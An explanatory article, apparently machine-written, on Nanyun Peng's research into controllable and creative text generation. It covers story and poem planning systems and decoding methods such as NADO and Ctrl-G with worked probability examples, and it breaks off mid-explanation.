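# Nanyun Peng's research on controllable and creative text generation

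## What it means to control a language model's text

Nanyun (Violet) Peng is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She works on controllable text generation, which means making a language model's output follow a plan, meet a stated condition or show a chosen quality such as formality. Her main test case has been creative writing. She and her students and co-authors have built systems that write stories, sonnets, puns and song lyrics, as well as more general methods for steering a model while it writes.

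Peng's doctoral work at Johns Hopkins University, finished in 2017, was on information extraction, the task of pulling names, relations and events out of a text. She describes this as close to the opposite of generation, but extraction tools later supplied the story plans from which her generation models learned. After her doctorate she spent three years at the University of Southern California and its Information Sciences Institute, then moved to UCLA in 2020. In January 2025, when she gave the talk *Controllable and Creative Natural Language Generation* (2025), she was an associate professor at UCLA and a visiting academic in Amazon's AGI organisation, a role she had held since 2021, according to her homepage.

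Peng changed fields through Communication with Computers, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its aim was to find tasks that a person and a computer could do much better together than either could alone. Peng's team chose creative composition, partly because people get stuck at it. In *UCLA Computer Scientist Breaks Through Writer's Block with AI* (2022), a profile from UCLA's Samueli engineering school, she says she hopes that text generation "can ultimately increase creativity", especially when people and computers write together. Her stated aim is therefore a writing partner, and one reason control matters to her is that such a partner would be of little help if people couldn't tell it what to write.

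### Writing from left to right

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It takes an input $x$ (a title, say, or a sentence to translate) and the tokens written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, the probability of a whole text $y$ is the product of these steps:

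$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Researchers call such models autoregressive. Decoding is the procedure that turns their probabilities into text. The simplest decoder takes the most likely token at every step. Another draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Beam search keeps several partial texts and returns the one with the best score. None of these methods changes a token after adding it to a text, so later tokens have to fit around it.

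Some conditions can be checked only once the text is finished. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) give a very simple example in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, in which a certain keyword has to appear at the end of the sentence. If the keyword is "winter", a sentence that opens with "In winter" has probably used it too early, while "The lake freezes" leaves room for it. The condition therefore matters from the first token, long before there is a finished sentence to check.

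Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence must end in "winter". The base model (the model before anyone adds control) starts 60 percent of its sentences with "The" and 40 percent with "In". Of those that start with "The", 5 percent end in "winter", compared with 1 percent of those that start with "In". So 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 of all its sentences start with "The" and end in "winter", and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 start with "In" and end in "winter". To meet the condition, a writer should therefore open with "The" about 88 percent of the time. The base model provides the 60 and 40 percent, but control also requires the 5 and 1 percent, which the model does not provide. Each of these is a success probability, the chance that the base model, continuing from the text so far, will end with an acceptable text.

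Computing a success probability exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that succeed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around $10^{94}$ continuations of twenty tokens, which is too many to enumerate, as Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*. The brute-force alternative is to let the model write freely and throw away the failures. That takes twenty attempts on average if the model succeeds 5 percent of the time, and ten thousand if it succeeds 0.01 percent of the time.

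The product formula is the chain rule of probability and holds for any distribution over texts, including one that contains only texts ending in "winter". So writing from left to right does not itself rule out perfect control. The right next-token probabilities exist, but calculating them takes too much computation.

### The scale from translation to poetry

Peng, in *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness* (2022), a short programme paper for an early-career track at the IJCAI conference, orders writing tasks by their conditional entropy, meaning how uncertain the output remains once the input is known. In symbols,

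$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

The value is zero if each input allows exactly one output, and three bits if it allows eight equally likely outputs. Peng puts machine translation, summarization and task-oriented dialogue at the low end, because the input largely determines what the output must say. Casual conversation is at the high end, along with stories, poems and lyrics written from a title. These open-ended tasks require common sense, knowledge of the world and coherence across many sentences, as well as fluent grammar. They also have no single correct output to check against, since two good poems with the same title may have nothing in common, while two good translations of a sentence resemble each other.

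The scale also helps explain what a plan is for. Extra information cannot raise conditional entropy, so for any plan $Z$, $H(Y \mid X, Z) \le H(Y \mid X)$. A title alone leaves a story almost entirely open. Adding an outline leaves much less to decide, and turning the outline into sentences starts to look like translation. Peng draws the same comparison when she describes the last step of her sonnet system as "translating" a sketch into verse. The openness has moved into the plan, which is short enough for a person to read and change.

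Tasks low on the scale can still require control. A translator may have very little choice about content but still need to choose between a formal and a casual register. Meng and colleagues tested their method on two tasks, one of which was controlling formality in translation.

Peng argues in the paper that generation models learn surface patterns (sequences of words) but miss the underlying meaning, the structure that connects sentences into a discourse, and background knowledge, including social norms. She attributes two seemingly separate problems to this. Long open-ended texts become incoherent and dull, and models reproduce or amplify the prejudices in their training text, for instance by placing words like "stupid" near female pronouns and "terrorism" near "Islam". Open-ended tasks make the second problem worse, because an input that specifies very little leaves the model more room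 to produce something offensive.

The paper offers this explanation without an experiment that isolates the cause, and the argument seems stronger for incoherence than for bias. A model that had learned only which words tend to follow which would plausibly write incoherent stories. But if a training text demeans a group, that is part of the text's meaning, and a model that captures meaning very well could learn it just as well. Learning social norms, the last item on Peng's list, would help with bias, though a model could learn a norm and still not follow it.

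The diagnosis also reflects its time, since the paper's examples of leading models date from 2019 and 2020. In the abstract of an October 2022 talk, *Controllable Text Generation For Open-World Creativity*, Peng (2022) still blamed "local surface patterns" learned in left-to-right order. By January 2025 her summary no longer mentioned surface patterns. She now argued that control becomes more pressing as models grow more capable, particularly in high-stakes uses, and she attributed the difficulty to next-word prediction itself. This later account holds up better. A capable model will meet many conditions when simply asked, meaning its probability of success is high from the start. But success is still not certain, and the sum over continuations is no easier to compute for a capable model.

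### Where control can enter

The earliest chance to control a text comes before any sentence is written. Peng's group splits writing into content planning, which decides what the text will contain, and surface realization, which turns the plan into sentences. Automatic story planners go back to the 1970s, but most relied on handmade plans or rules, which took a lot of work or tied the system to one domain. Peng's group instead used extraction tools to recover entities, events and time relations from existing texts, and trained models on the results. She calls these plans "silver standard" because a machine made them and they contain more errors than a careful human annotator's would, but they have the great advantage that the tools can extract them from any collection of stories.

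A plan does not guarantee that the text will follow it. In Plan-and-Write, the group's 2019 story system, slightly under 80 percent of the planned keywords appeared in the finished stories, a share known as the system's coverage. The missing keywords are a large part of why Peng went on to work on stricter forms of control.

Developers can also build control into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the desired kind of text. A common version puts a topic or style label before each example, so that a user can later supply the label to get matching text. Retraining changes the model's design or trains it from scratch.

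Preference training, which developers widely use to shape how chatbots behave, belongs to this family. They collect pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one marked, and adjust the model's weights to make responses like the better one more likely. Often they first train a second model to predict which response people would prefer, then use its scores as a reward.

All these methods change how likely a good output is. Zhang and colleagues stress that fine-tuning and prompting (describing the condition in the input) are approximate by nature and cannot guarantee that a given text will meet the condition.

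The remaining place to apply control is decoding, where the weights stay fixed and the control acts on the choice of each token. Peng classifies these methods as "post-processing", a slightly misleading name because they are applied after training but while the model is generating text. Her group has changed the search procedure to favour texts that meet the constraint, and has also used an auxiliary model to alter the next-token probabilities.

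Peng mostly chooses this family for efficiency, since language models have billions of parameters and fine-tuning or retraining one for each new kind of control is wasteful. Meng and colleagues add that their method treats the base model as a black box and does not modify it. They also report the usual complaint that methods in this family generate text slowly and that the text is poor, and they present their method as an exception.

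Whether control at decoding time is more efficient than fine-tuning, however, depends on how often the requirement changes. Fine-tuning is done once and serves every later request, while control at decoding time adds some computation to each text. For a permanent requirement, such as a polite tone in every reply, fine-tuning may well be more efficient. Control at decoding time looks much better when the requirement changes from one request to the next, such as a set of five words, a rhyme or a file format, as it does in nearly all of Peng's creative tasks.

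The approach is still useful as models improve. Deng, Kung and Peng (2026) found that large models often do worse at tasks such as mathematical reasoning when the prompt combines the problem with strict rules for the answer's format. In their method, Deco-G, the model solves the problem while a separate module controls the format during decoding.

Peng has also pursued a more radical option, giving up left-to-right order. An insertion-based model can start with the required words and add others between them, but a token's final position is unknown until the text is complete. The method that Peng and her student Sidi Lu proposed in 2021 therefore encodes each token's position only relative to the words already present. According to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Science Professor Receives NSF Early Career Award for Language Model Research*, the US National Science Foundation is supporting this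 line of work with a five-year grant of $586,000, which Peng's homepage dates to 2024. However, an insertion-based model cannot simply reuse the abilities of large pretrained models, because almost all of them write from left to right. In 2022 Peng still described the first insertion model pretrained on a large scale as an ambition.

### Hard constraints and attributes

So far, "condition" has covered both hard constraints and attributes. A text either meets or fails a hard constraint, such as containing the words "dog" and "frisbee" or following a given file format. An attribute, such as formality, sentiment or harmlessness, comes in degrees, and reasonable readers may disagree about where a text falls.

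Meng and colleagues define both kinds of control in the same way. They assume a function $C(x,y)$, which they call an oracle, that returns 1 if the finished text is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. For keywords, the function simply looks for the words. For formality, it is a classifier, a model that has learned from examples to tell formal sentences from informal ones. Formality is a matter of degree, but the classifier reduces it to a yes or no, so the same steering method can work for both.

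The mathematics is the same whether a rule or a classifier checks the text, but passing the check means something different in each case. Text that passes a keyword rule contains the keywords, whereas a sentence that passes a formality classifier may not be formal, because any errors in the classifier carry over into the control. Steering can make this worse, since it favours whatever the classifier accepts, including sentences it accepts wrongly. A method can therefore pass its check every time and still miss the quality its designers wanted, a gap that is small for a word list but could be very large for harmlessness.

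Meng and colleagues also allow a looser requirement, in which a condition must hold at a chosen rate, such as 80 percent of the generated sentences being about sports. Testing this takes a large sample, because no single sentence can meet or violate the requirement. Bias, as Peng defines it, also cannot be judged from a single text, because it is a difference between the texts a model produces about one group of people and those it produces about another.

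## Planning stories and poems before writing them

Peng's group first applied planning to stories. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2019) built *Plan-and-Write*, a system that takes only a title, plans a five-sentence story and then writes it. The group's later systems use much larger models and far more detailed plans, but most of them still plan before they write.

### Plan-and-Write

Yao and colleagues extracted their training plans from existing stories with RAKE, a keyword extractor that weighs each word by its frequency and its links to other words in the text. They kept the most important word from each sentence, in story order, to form a five-word storyline.

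Their example is a human-written story called "The Bike Accident". Carrie has just learned to ride but has no bike, so she sneaks rides on her sister's. On a hill she gets nervous and hits a wall, bending the frame and gashing her leg. The extracted storyline is Carrie → bike → sneak → nervous → leg. It preserves the order of events and includes a word from every sentence, but it leaves out the crash, so anyone writing from it would have to infer the main event from the title.

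Yao and colleagues trained two neural networks on these storylines, a planner that produces keywords and a writer that turns them into sentences. They compared two ways of combining them. In the static schema, the planner finishes the whole storyline before the writer starts. If $t$ is the title, $l_i$ the $i$-th keyword and $s_i$ the $i$-th sentence, the two networks compute

$$p(l_i \mid t, l_{<i}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(s_i \mid t, l_1,\dots,l_5, s_{<i})$$

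In the dynamic schema, planning and writing alternate, one keyword and one sentence at a time:

$$p(l_i \mid t, s_{<i}, l_{i-1}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(s_i \mid t, s_{<i}, l_i)$$

When a static writer generates the first sentence of Carrie's story, its input already includes "leg", so the sentence can set up the injury. A dynamic writer has only "Carrie" at that point, but the dynamic planner takes the sentences written so far as input and can adapt the plan to them.

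The storyline also provided a simple way to reduce repetition, a common fault of neural text at the time. Forbidding repeated keywords in a five-word list is much easier than detecting repeated content in finished prose.

The data came from ROCStories, a collection of 98,161 five-sentence stories about everyday events. For comparison, Yao and colleagues trained two similar networks that did not use plans, one that wrote the whole story from the title and one that wrote a sentence at a time. They recruited 233 crowdworkers to compare pairs of stories for 300 titles, with five judgments per pair. The table gives the percentage of judgments that favoured each side, and the rest favoured neither.

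| Better story | Static / no plan | Dynamic / no plan | Static / dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 38.5 / 16.3 | 35.8 / 12.9 | 38.0 / 21.5 |
| Coherent | 39.4 / 32.3 | 37.2 / 28.6 | 49.5 / 28.3 |
| Interesting | 39.5 / 35.7 | 43.5 / 26.7 | 42.6 / 34.4 |
| Overall | 40.9 / 34.2 | 42.9 / 27.0 | 50.1 / 30.1 |

Raters favoured planning in every comparison, but static planning had only a small overall advantage over no plan. Among judgments that favoured one story, the planned version won about 54 percent overall and 70 percent for keeping to the topic, its clearest advantage. Yao and colleagues also fitted a regression to see what drove overall preference. Keeping to the topic, where planning had helped most, carried the least weight, at about 20 percent, compared with 41 for coherence and 39 for interest.

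The preference for static over dynamic planning was stronger, at about 62 percent of decided judgments, and static planning gained most in coherence. This fits the idea that knowing the ending in advance helps. However, raters agreed only modestly, with kappa ranging from 0.30 to 0.42 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). A seven-point gap in the overall score therefore only weakly predicts which of two particular stories a reader would like.

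Yao and colleagues also read the static system's stories for 50 titles and found that the main problems were drifting off topic, repetition and contradiction. In one story, Joe needs glasses, has no money, finds a pair he likes and buys them. Each sentence follows plausibly from the one before. A list of keywords can contain "money" and "bought", but it can't show that having no money should stop Joe from buying the glasses.

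The story-writing model also left out some of the planned words. Coverage was 75 percent for the dynamic schema and 78 percent for the static one. At 78 percent, a story omits about one word of a five-word storyline on average, and if the omissions were independent, only about 29 percent of stories would contain all five.

### Richer plans and longer stories

Plan-and-Write grew out of a pilot, *Towards Controllable Story Generation* (Peng, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2018), which tried two kinds of control. One was a keyword storyline, which at this stage had to come from a person or an existing story. The other was a label specifying a happy or sad ending. For the training data, these labels came from a classifier trained on 3,980 crowd-labelled stories. It was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for always guessing "happy".

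In the ending test, described in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Storytelling* (2018), each system received four sentences and had to supply the fifth. Where one system had the highest rating, the controlled model, which was given a single label for the requested mood, was the most faithful to that mood 52.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for an uncontrolled model that was not given the label. Each of the two was rated the most coherent 41.8 percent of the time, although the controlled model's average coherence score was slightly lower (3.37 against 3.54 out of 5).

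In *Plan, Write, and Revise*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Feng and Peng (2019) gave crowdworkers five minutes to improve a machine-written story by changing its storyline, its sentences or both. Independent readers rated the machine's unaided stories 2.34 out of 5, compared with 3.21 when people edited only the storyline and 3.70 when they edited only the sentences. Many people in the storyline-only group were frustrated because the model often ignored uncommon phrases in the storyline.

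The group next tried to improve the plans. In *Poetics*, Aristotle ranks the choice and arrangement of events as the most important element of a story, followed by character, relevant content and diction. *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) turned the first three into classifiers that score a plot while the planner produces it. Each plot listed verbs with their subjects and objects, which is much closer to a sequence of events than five keywords are.

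Each classifier learned to tell plots extracted from human stories from damaged versions of them. For events, the damage was a shuffled order, either of whole sentences, of events within a sentence or of verbs alone. For characters, it was a wrong character inserted at some point, and for relevance, a plot taken from another prompt. If $x$ is the prompt, $z$ a plot and $a_j(x,z)$ the probability that classifier $j$ assigns to the plot being genuine, the combined score is

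$$f_\lambda(x,z) = \sum_i \log p(z_i \mid z_{<i}, x) + \sum_j \lambda_j\, a_j(x,z)$$

The weights $\lambda_j$ are learned from human plots. (The 2020 paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, but its training rule gives human plots higher scores, so the sign here follows the matching formula in *Plan, Write, and Revise*.) As an invented example, suppose plot A has a log probability of −20 and plot B has −21. If a single classifier of weight 2 gives A 0.2 and B 0.9, the totals are −19.6 and −19.2, so B ranks higher because its better structure outweighs its lower probability.

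Human evaluation gave mixed results. On 110 prompts, raters scored stories from 1 to 5. Their scores favoured the rescored plots for relevance and a model without any plan for overall quality, but the differences were too small to be reliable. In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred stories from rescored plots on both measures, by statistically significant margins. The pairwise choices are probably better evidence, since the numerical ratings required people to read five long stories at once. The story-writing model used slightly less of the rescored plots, about 72 percent of their words, compared with 75 percent for plots that weren't rescored.

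Plans could also specify when events happen relative to each other. Peng summarizes a 2022 system that marked pairs of planned events as "before", "after" or "vague", so that a story could include a flashback instead of telling everything chronologically.

Large general-purpose models then made it possible to plan without training a planner. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) prompted GPT-3 to expand a premise into a setting, a few characters and a three-point outline. For each passage, the system assembled a new prompt from the relevant parts of the plan, summaries of earlier events and the most recent text. It then ranked several possible continuations and tried to correct factual contradictions. The stories ran to 2,000–2,500 words, but GPT-3 could process only about 1,000 tokens at a time, so without the repeated plan and summaries it would have had no information about the beginning.

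Raters judged 60.0 percent of the Re3 stories coherent, compared with 45.7 percent for GPT-3 continuing from its own recent text, and relevance to the premise rose from 44.0 to 64.0 percent. Yang and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time. Without the plan, 46.7 percent of stories were coherent, compared with 63.3 percent for the full system in the same test. Removing the ranking step, which selects among drafts, lowered coherence almost as much (42.3 percent, against 56.0 for the full system in that comparison), while removing the correction step made little difference.

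Three outline points are very few for a story of that length. A follow-up, *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022), expanded each point into smaller events and expanded those again, attaching a setting and characters to every item. A separate controller adjusted the model's next-token probabilities to keep each passage close to its outline item, and its influence increased the longer the passage took to reach the event in that item. Compared with Re3, the share of passages judged coherent rose by 22.5 percentage points, the share judged relevant to the outline by 28.2, and the share judged interesting by 20.7.

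In 20 sessions where users edited the outline before the system wrote the story, users said in 80 percent of responses that DOC gave them more control, compared with 5 percent for Re3. But only 58.5 percent of DOC's short passages contained the event at the lowest level of the outline. With the controller switched off, the figure was 37.8 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Plan-and-Write's 78 percent, which counted single words, but they show that a capable model could still miss much of a detailed plan. Turning the controller up further made the text narrow and repetitive.

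### Sonnets, puns and lyrics

Poetry adds requirements of form to those of content. A Shakespearean sonnet has fourteen lines in a set metre, with a fixed rhyme scheme, and a model writing from left to right reaches the rhyming word last, when the rest of the line is already in place. The sonnet system that Yufei Tian and Peng published in 2022 therefore settles much of the poem in advance. It is "zero-shot" in the sense that it learned from news and stories and never trained on poems. Peng describes four steps:

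1. **Content planning:** A planner produces several keywords for each line, so that the poem has a connected subject.
2. **Rhyme pairing:** The system finds rhyming words for the ends of lines.
3. **Polishing:** It adds similes and imagery to the keywords, because news and ordinary stories contain less figurative language than verse.
4. **Constrained decoding:** The writer produces the lines, while a search procedure enforces metre and rhyme and works in the planned keywords.

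According to Peng, human judges found the results more coherent, poetic, creative and moving than those of strong baselines. This was possible without training on poems because a model can learn from news and stories which ideas belong together, and rules can supply the metre and rhyme.

Puns need a smaller plan, built around one pair of words. In *Pun Generation with Surprise* (2019), He He, Peng and Percy Liang started from pairs such as "died" and "dyed". They wanted the word on the page to be surprising beside its immediate neighbours but make sense in the wider sentence. So they took an ordinary sentence containing "died", replaced it with "dyed" and inserted a word related to dyeing near the start. Human judges accepted 31 percent of the results as successful puns, about three times the rate for a neural baseline. *REFFLY* (2025), by Songyan Zhao, Peng and colleagues, starts from a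 full draft and revises it until the words fit a given melody. The draft serves as a plan because it fixes the meaning before the words are fitted to the music. The draft can be any text, so the system can also adapt a translated song or an ordinary paragraph. Zhao and colleagues reported gains of about 25 percent in musicality and text quality over baselines including GPT-4.

### Whether explicit plans still help

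Most of these experiments used models far weaker than current ones, and a 2019 network's trouble with five sentences is no longer a reason to plan. Two 2024 studies from Peng's group showed how much the problem had already changed. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, Fabrice Harel-Canada, Peng and colleagues had readers rate stories for qualities such as empathy and emotional force. GPT-4's stories matched or beat highly rated human stories from Reddit. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Yufei Tian, Peng and colleagues compared plots and found that model-written stories were uniformly positive and lacked tension. The two findings are compatible because a reader can find one story moving without knowing that the model's other plots follow the same pattern.

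Tian and colleagues also found that explicitly telling the model about story arcs and turning points improved suspense, emotional intensity and diversity by more than 40 percent. *Creative Planning with Language Models*, a 2025 tutorial that Peng co-taught, called planning a critical gap in how models do creative work. Because this claim comes from researchers who have spent years on planning, tests by other groups carry extra weight.

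*STORYTELLER* (2025), from researchers in China and Australia, compared planned and unplanned stories on 200 prompts. Its planner represents each event as a subject, verb and object, and checks a proposed event against earlier ones before accepting it. Unplanned stories by GPT-4o were the reference, with a score of 50. Stories written with the new planner scored 89.4 overall, and those written with an updated version of DOC scored 50.9, although GPT-4o wrote both. Unplanned stories from a model built for long outputs scored 62.7. On this test, planning with consistency checks did very well, but an outline alone did not guarantee a better story.

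The exact scores may be unreliable, because GPT-4o was also the judge and the reference stories averaged 1,076 words, while both planners wrote more than 7,000. DOC roughly matched the coherence of stories one-seventh as long, which may itself be an achievement. The winner's overall score was also well above its scores for creativity, coherence, engagement and relevance, which ranged from 66.5 to 77.6, so it is unclear what the overall score measured. Length alone can't explain the high overall score, because another model that wrote without a plan produced over 5,000 words and scored 18.3.

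*SENSE* (2026) plans rises and falls in mood for visual novels, which are illustrated interactive fiction with branching plots. Language-model judges rated the full system highest for empathy and overall quality, and the share of strongly emotional sentences rose from 15.3 percent in the baseline to 23.6 percent. But the plan mostly changed whether events were pleasant or unpleasant. Arousal, the intensity of the emotion, stayed close to what the underlying model normally produces. A plan may need to specify tension directly, as in the study by Tian and colleagues.

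The most visible weakness of recent models is that their stories resemble one another. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five versions of the request "Write a story". Eleven words accounted for much of the repetition, and 88.3 percent of the stories contained at least one of them. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories, and a character called Elias in 26.5 percent. The name Elias was about 900 times more frequent in these stories than in a collection of contemporary novels.

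Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in the public training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model. Fewer than 4 percent of the stories used after its initial training contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0 percent in the fine-tuning examples to 8.0 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the final reinforcement-learning stage. This suggests that preference training amplified a rare kind of story, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that it did so because such stories were safe. They used small models and minimal prompts, but they report similar behaviour with more complex prompts and with larger models from the same families.

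Other studies make it unlikely that the lighthouse is a quirk of those prompts. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, gave ten models prompts from a Reddit writing forum and found their stories more alike than the human ones. Neither raising the randomness of decoding nor telling the models what to avoid made the stories much more varied. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found similar repetition in names and opening phrases. One Spanish phrase for turning a story midway recurred in all 20 models tested.

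A plan from a person should help make stories less alike, since a request for a story about a bicycle theft in Lagos already rules out the usual lighthouse. A plan from the model is less promising, because it may well contain the same common details as the model's stories, such as the name Elias. The Aristotelian study gives some evidence for this concern. Across its stories, the share of repeated three-word phrases was 65.1 percent without a plan, 63.8 percent with a plain plan and 64.1 percent with a rescored one. Those models were far weaker than today's, and Hamilton and Mimno did not test planned stories. A direct test would have the same current models write from outlines by many different people and from their own outlines, then compare how much the stories in each group resemble one another.

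## Steering each next word toward a constraint

Plan-and-Write did not force its story-writing model to use the planned words. Peng's group later developed methods that steer the model's choice of every token. They all use the success probability, which is the chance that the finished text will meet the constraint given the words so far. Calculating it exactly takes too much computation, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

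### Reweighting by the chance of success

Let $R(y_{\le i})$ be the success probability after the first $i$ tokens. To control the base model, multiply the probability of each possible next token by the success probability after that token, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Leaving out the input $x$, which stays fixed, the rule is

$$q(y_i \mid y_{<i}) = p(y_i \mid y_{<i})\,\frac{R(y_{\le i})}{R(y_{\le i-1})}$$

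Suppose a sentence must contain "frisbee" and so far reads "The dog". The base model continues with "slept" 70 percent of the time and "chased" 30 percent. Its completed sentences contain "frisbee" 1 percent of the time after "slept" and 20 percent after "chased". The probability that a sentence starting with "The dog" will contain "frisbee" is therefore 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067. The guided probability of "slept" falls to 0.007/0.067, or about 0.10, and that of "chased" rises to about 0.90.

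A simpler kind of control only bans tokens that would make success impossible. Here it would leave the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3, because "frisbee" can still appear after either verb. It would ban a token only when the sentence was about to end without "frisbee", and by then the word might not fit.

Over a whole text, the ratios in the rule cancel and leave

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,C(y)}{R(\varnothing)}$$

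where $C(y)$ is 1 if the checker accepts the text and 0 if it doesn't, and $R(\varnothing)$ is the success probability before the first token. This is the base model conditioned on success, the same distribution that results from letting the model write freely and throwing away the failures. Starting from "The dog", that would take about 15 attempts on average. With exact success probabilities, the rule needs one.

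The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of acceptable texts. If one acceptable sentence is twice as likely as another under the base model, it stays twice as likely under control. This kind of control therefore doesn't correct the base model's other faults. Meng and colleagues steered a translation model toward formal English and found that it still handled the repeated words of casual Spanish speech badly.

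They derive the formula by looking for the distribution $q$ closest to the base model $p$ among those that never produce a rejected text. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of its arguments. The paper writes the objective as $KL(p\,\|\,q)$, but this is infinite whenever $p$ gives a rejected text any probability, since $q$ must give it none. The stated solution actually minimizes $KL(q\,\|\,p)$, and the minimum is $-\ln R(\varnothing)$, so control has to move the model further when success is rarer.

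### Learning the success probability from samples

Meng and colleagues' method, NADO (short for NeurAlly-Decomposed Oracle), trains a small neural network $R_\theta$ to predict the success probability. The training data need no human labels. The base model writes a batch of texts, the checker marks each one 1 or 0, and every prefix of a text receives the mark of the whole. For each text, the network minimizes

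$$-\sum_i \big[\,C(y)\log R_\theta(y_{\le i}) + (1-C(y))\log(1-R_\theta(y_{\le i}))\,\big]$$

A single mark is a crude label for a prefix such as "The dog slept". But if 1 percent of the sampled sentences with that opening succeed, the average loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.01, the correct probability of success.

Training also penalizes predictions that contradict one another. True success probabilities satisfy a consistency condition:

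$$\sum_{y_i} p(y_i \mid y_{<i})\,R(y_{\le i}) = R(y_{\le i-1})$$

In the example, a network that predicts 0.01 after "slept" and 0.20 after "chased" must predict 0.067 after "The dog" to be consistent. Meng and colleagues prove that if every prediction is within a factor $\delta$ of the truth, the divergence between the ideal controlled distribution and the actual one is below $(2L+2)\ln\delta$ for a text of $L$ tokens. If the predictions are also consistent, the bound falls to $2\ln\delta$, regardless of length. With errors of up to 10 percent ($\delta = 1.1$) and 20 tokens, the bound is 0.19 instead of 4.0.

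The bound assumes that the network is nearly right for every possible prefix, which training on samples cannot ensure. It also does not hold for prefixes that make success impossible. The true value for these is zero, but a neural network's prediction is normally at least slightly above zero, so NADO makes failure unlikely without ruling it out.

The main test was CommonGen, a benchmark that supplies three to five everyday words and asks for a natural sentence containing all of them, in any order and any inflected form. The base model was OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, released in 2019 and fine-tuned on the task. NADO raised coverage, the share of supplied words that appear in the output, from 87.0 to 97.1 percent. It also raised BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human-written sentences in sequences of up to four words, from 23.5 to 30.8. Given "kid", "room" and "dance", the base model wrote about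 a boy and girl dancing in a room, and the controlled model wrote "A kid is dancing in the room." In a harder test, the base model was not given the keywords, so all the control had to come from NADO, which still raised coverage from 8.5 to 96.1 percent.

Coverage gives partial credit, so a sentence with four of its five required words scores 80 percent. When Zhang and colleagues reran NADO on CommonGen, only 88.8 percent of its sentences contained all the required words.

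In the translation test, NADO raised BLEU against formal reference translations from 16.98 to 21.04 and the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.53. FUDGE, a 2021 method that multiplies the base model's word probabilities by the prediction of a classifier not trained on that model's own samples, reached 17.96 and 0.51. The gain in translation quality is clear, but the gain in formality is harder to interpret because the classifier that guided NADO and the one that scored the results were trained on the same dataset and could make the same mistakes. Some changes were also superficial. For one fragment, the base model wrote "where there's trouble", and NADO only capitalized the first letter. The human version was "That's when trouble arises."

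NADO is hardest to train when the base model rarely satisfies the constraint, which is also when control is most needed. Meng and colleagues drew 32 texts for each set of keywords. If the base model succeeds once in ten thousand attempts, there is about a 0.3 percent chance that 32 texts include a success, so the network has almost nothing to learn from. To address this, they used a partly trained network to guide the sampling, then weighted each text to correct for the guidance.

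*DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that rare successes make the training signal very noisy. Its method collects distinct texts and weights each by its probability under the base model rather than by how often it is sampled. It also separates the network's ranking of next tokens from its estimate of the overall chance of success, because doubling every success probability would leave the guided probabilities unchanged. With only four samples per input, it reached 96.7 percent coverage on CommonGen, compared with 87.4 percent for the original method.

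Another variant, DiNADO-Merge, changes the base model's weights and infers the success probabilities by comparing the new model with the old one. It reached 98.5 percent coverage and adds no computation during text generation. The method is effectively fine-tuning supervised by a checker, so each new kind of constraint requires retraining.

### Computing the success probability with a simpler model

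GeLaTo, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this retraining. It looks ahead with a hidden Markov model (HMM) instead of the base model, because an HMM is simple enough to allow an exact calculation. At each step the HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. Two different openings that lead to the same hidden state give the same probabilities for what follows, so the calculation can treat them together instead of listing every continuation. GeLaTo distills the base model into an HMM with 4,096 states by training the HMM on text sampled from the base model.

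The calculation also has to track how much of the constraint the text has already met. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, do this with a finite automaton, a small machine that reads tokens and moves between states according to fixed rules. Their system is called Ctrl-G. For "frisbee", treated as one token, two states are enough:

- **State A (not yet seen):** "frisbee" moves the automaton to state B, and any other token leaves it in A.
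- **State B (seen):** every token leaves it in B.

For "The dog chased the frisbee", the automaton starts in A, stays there for four words and moves to B at the fifth. It accepts a text that ends in B. (GPT-2 splits "frisbee" into three tokens, which takes two more states.)

Ctrl-G then works backwards from the end. Write $z$ for the HMM's hidden state, $s$ for the automaton's state and $\delta(s,w)$ for the automaton's state after reading token $w$. The success probability at step $t$ is

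$$R_t(z,s) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z) \sum_{w} P(w \mid z')\,R_{t+1}(z', \delta(s,w))$$

At the last step, the success probability is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. Suppose an HMM has a single state in which "frisbee" always has a probability of 0.1. In state A, the success probability is 0.1 with one token left and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 with two left. In state B, it is always 1. A real HMM has thousands of states, but the procedure is the same, and Ctrl-G runs it once before writing begins.

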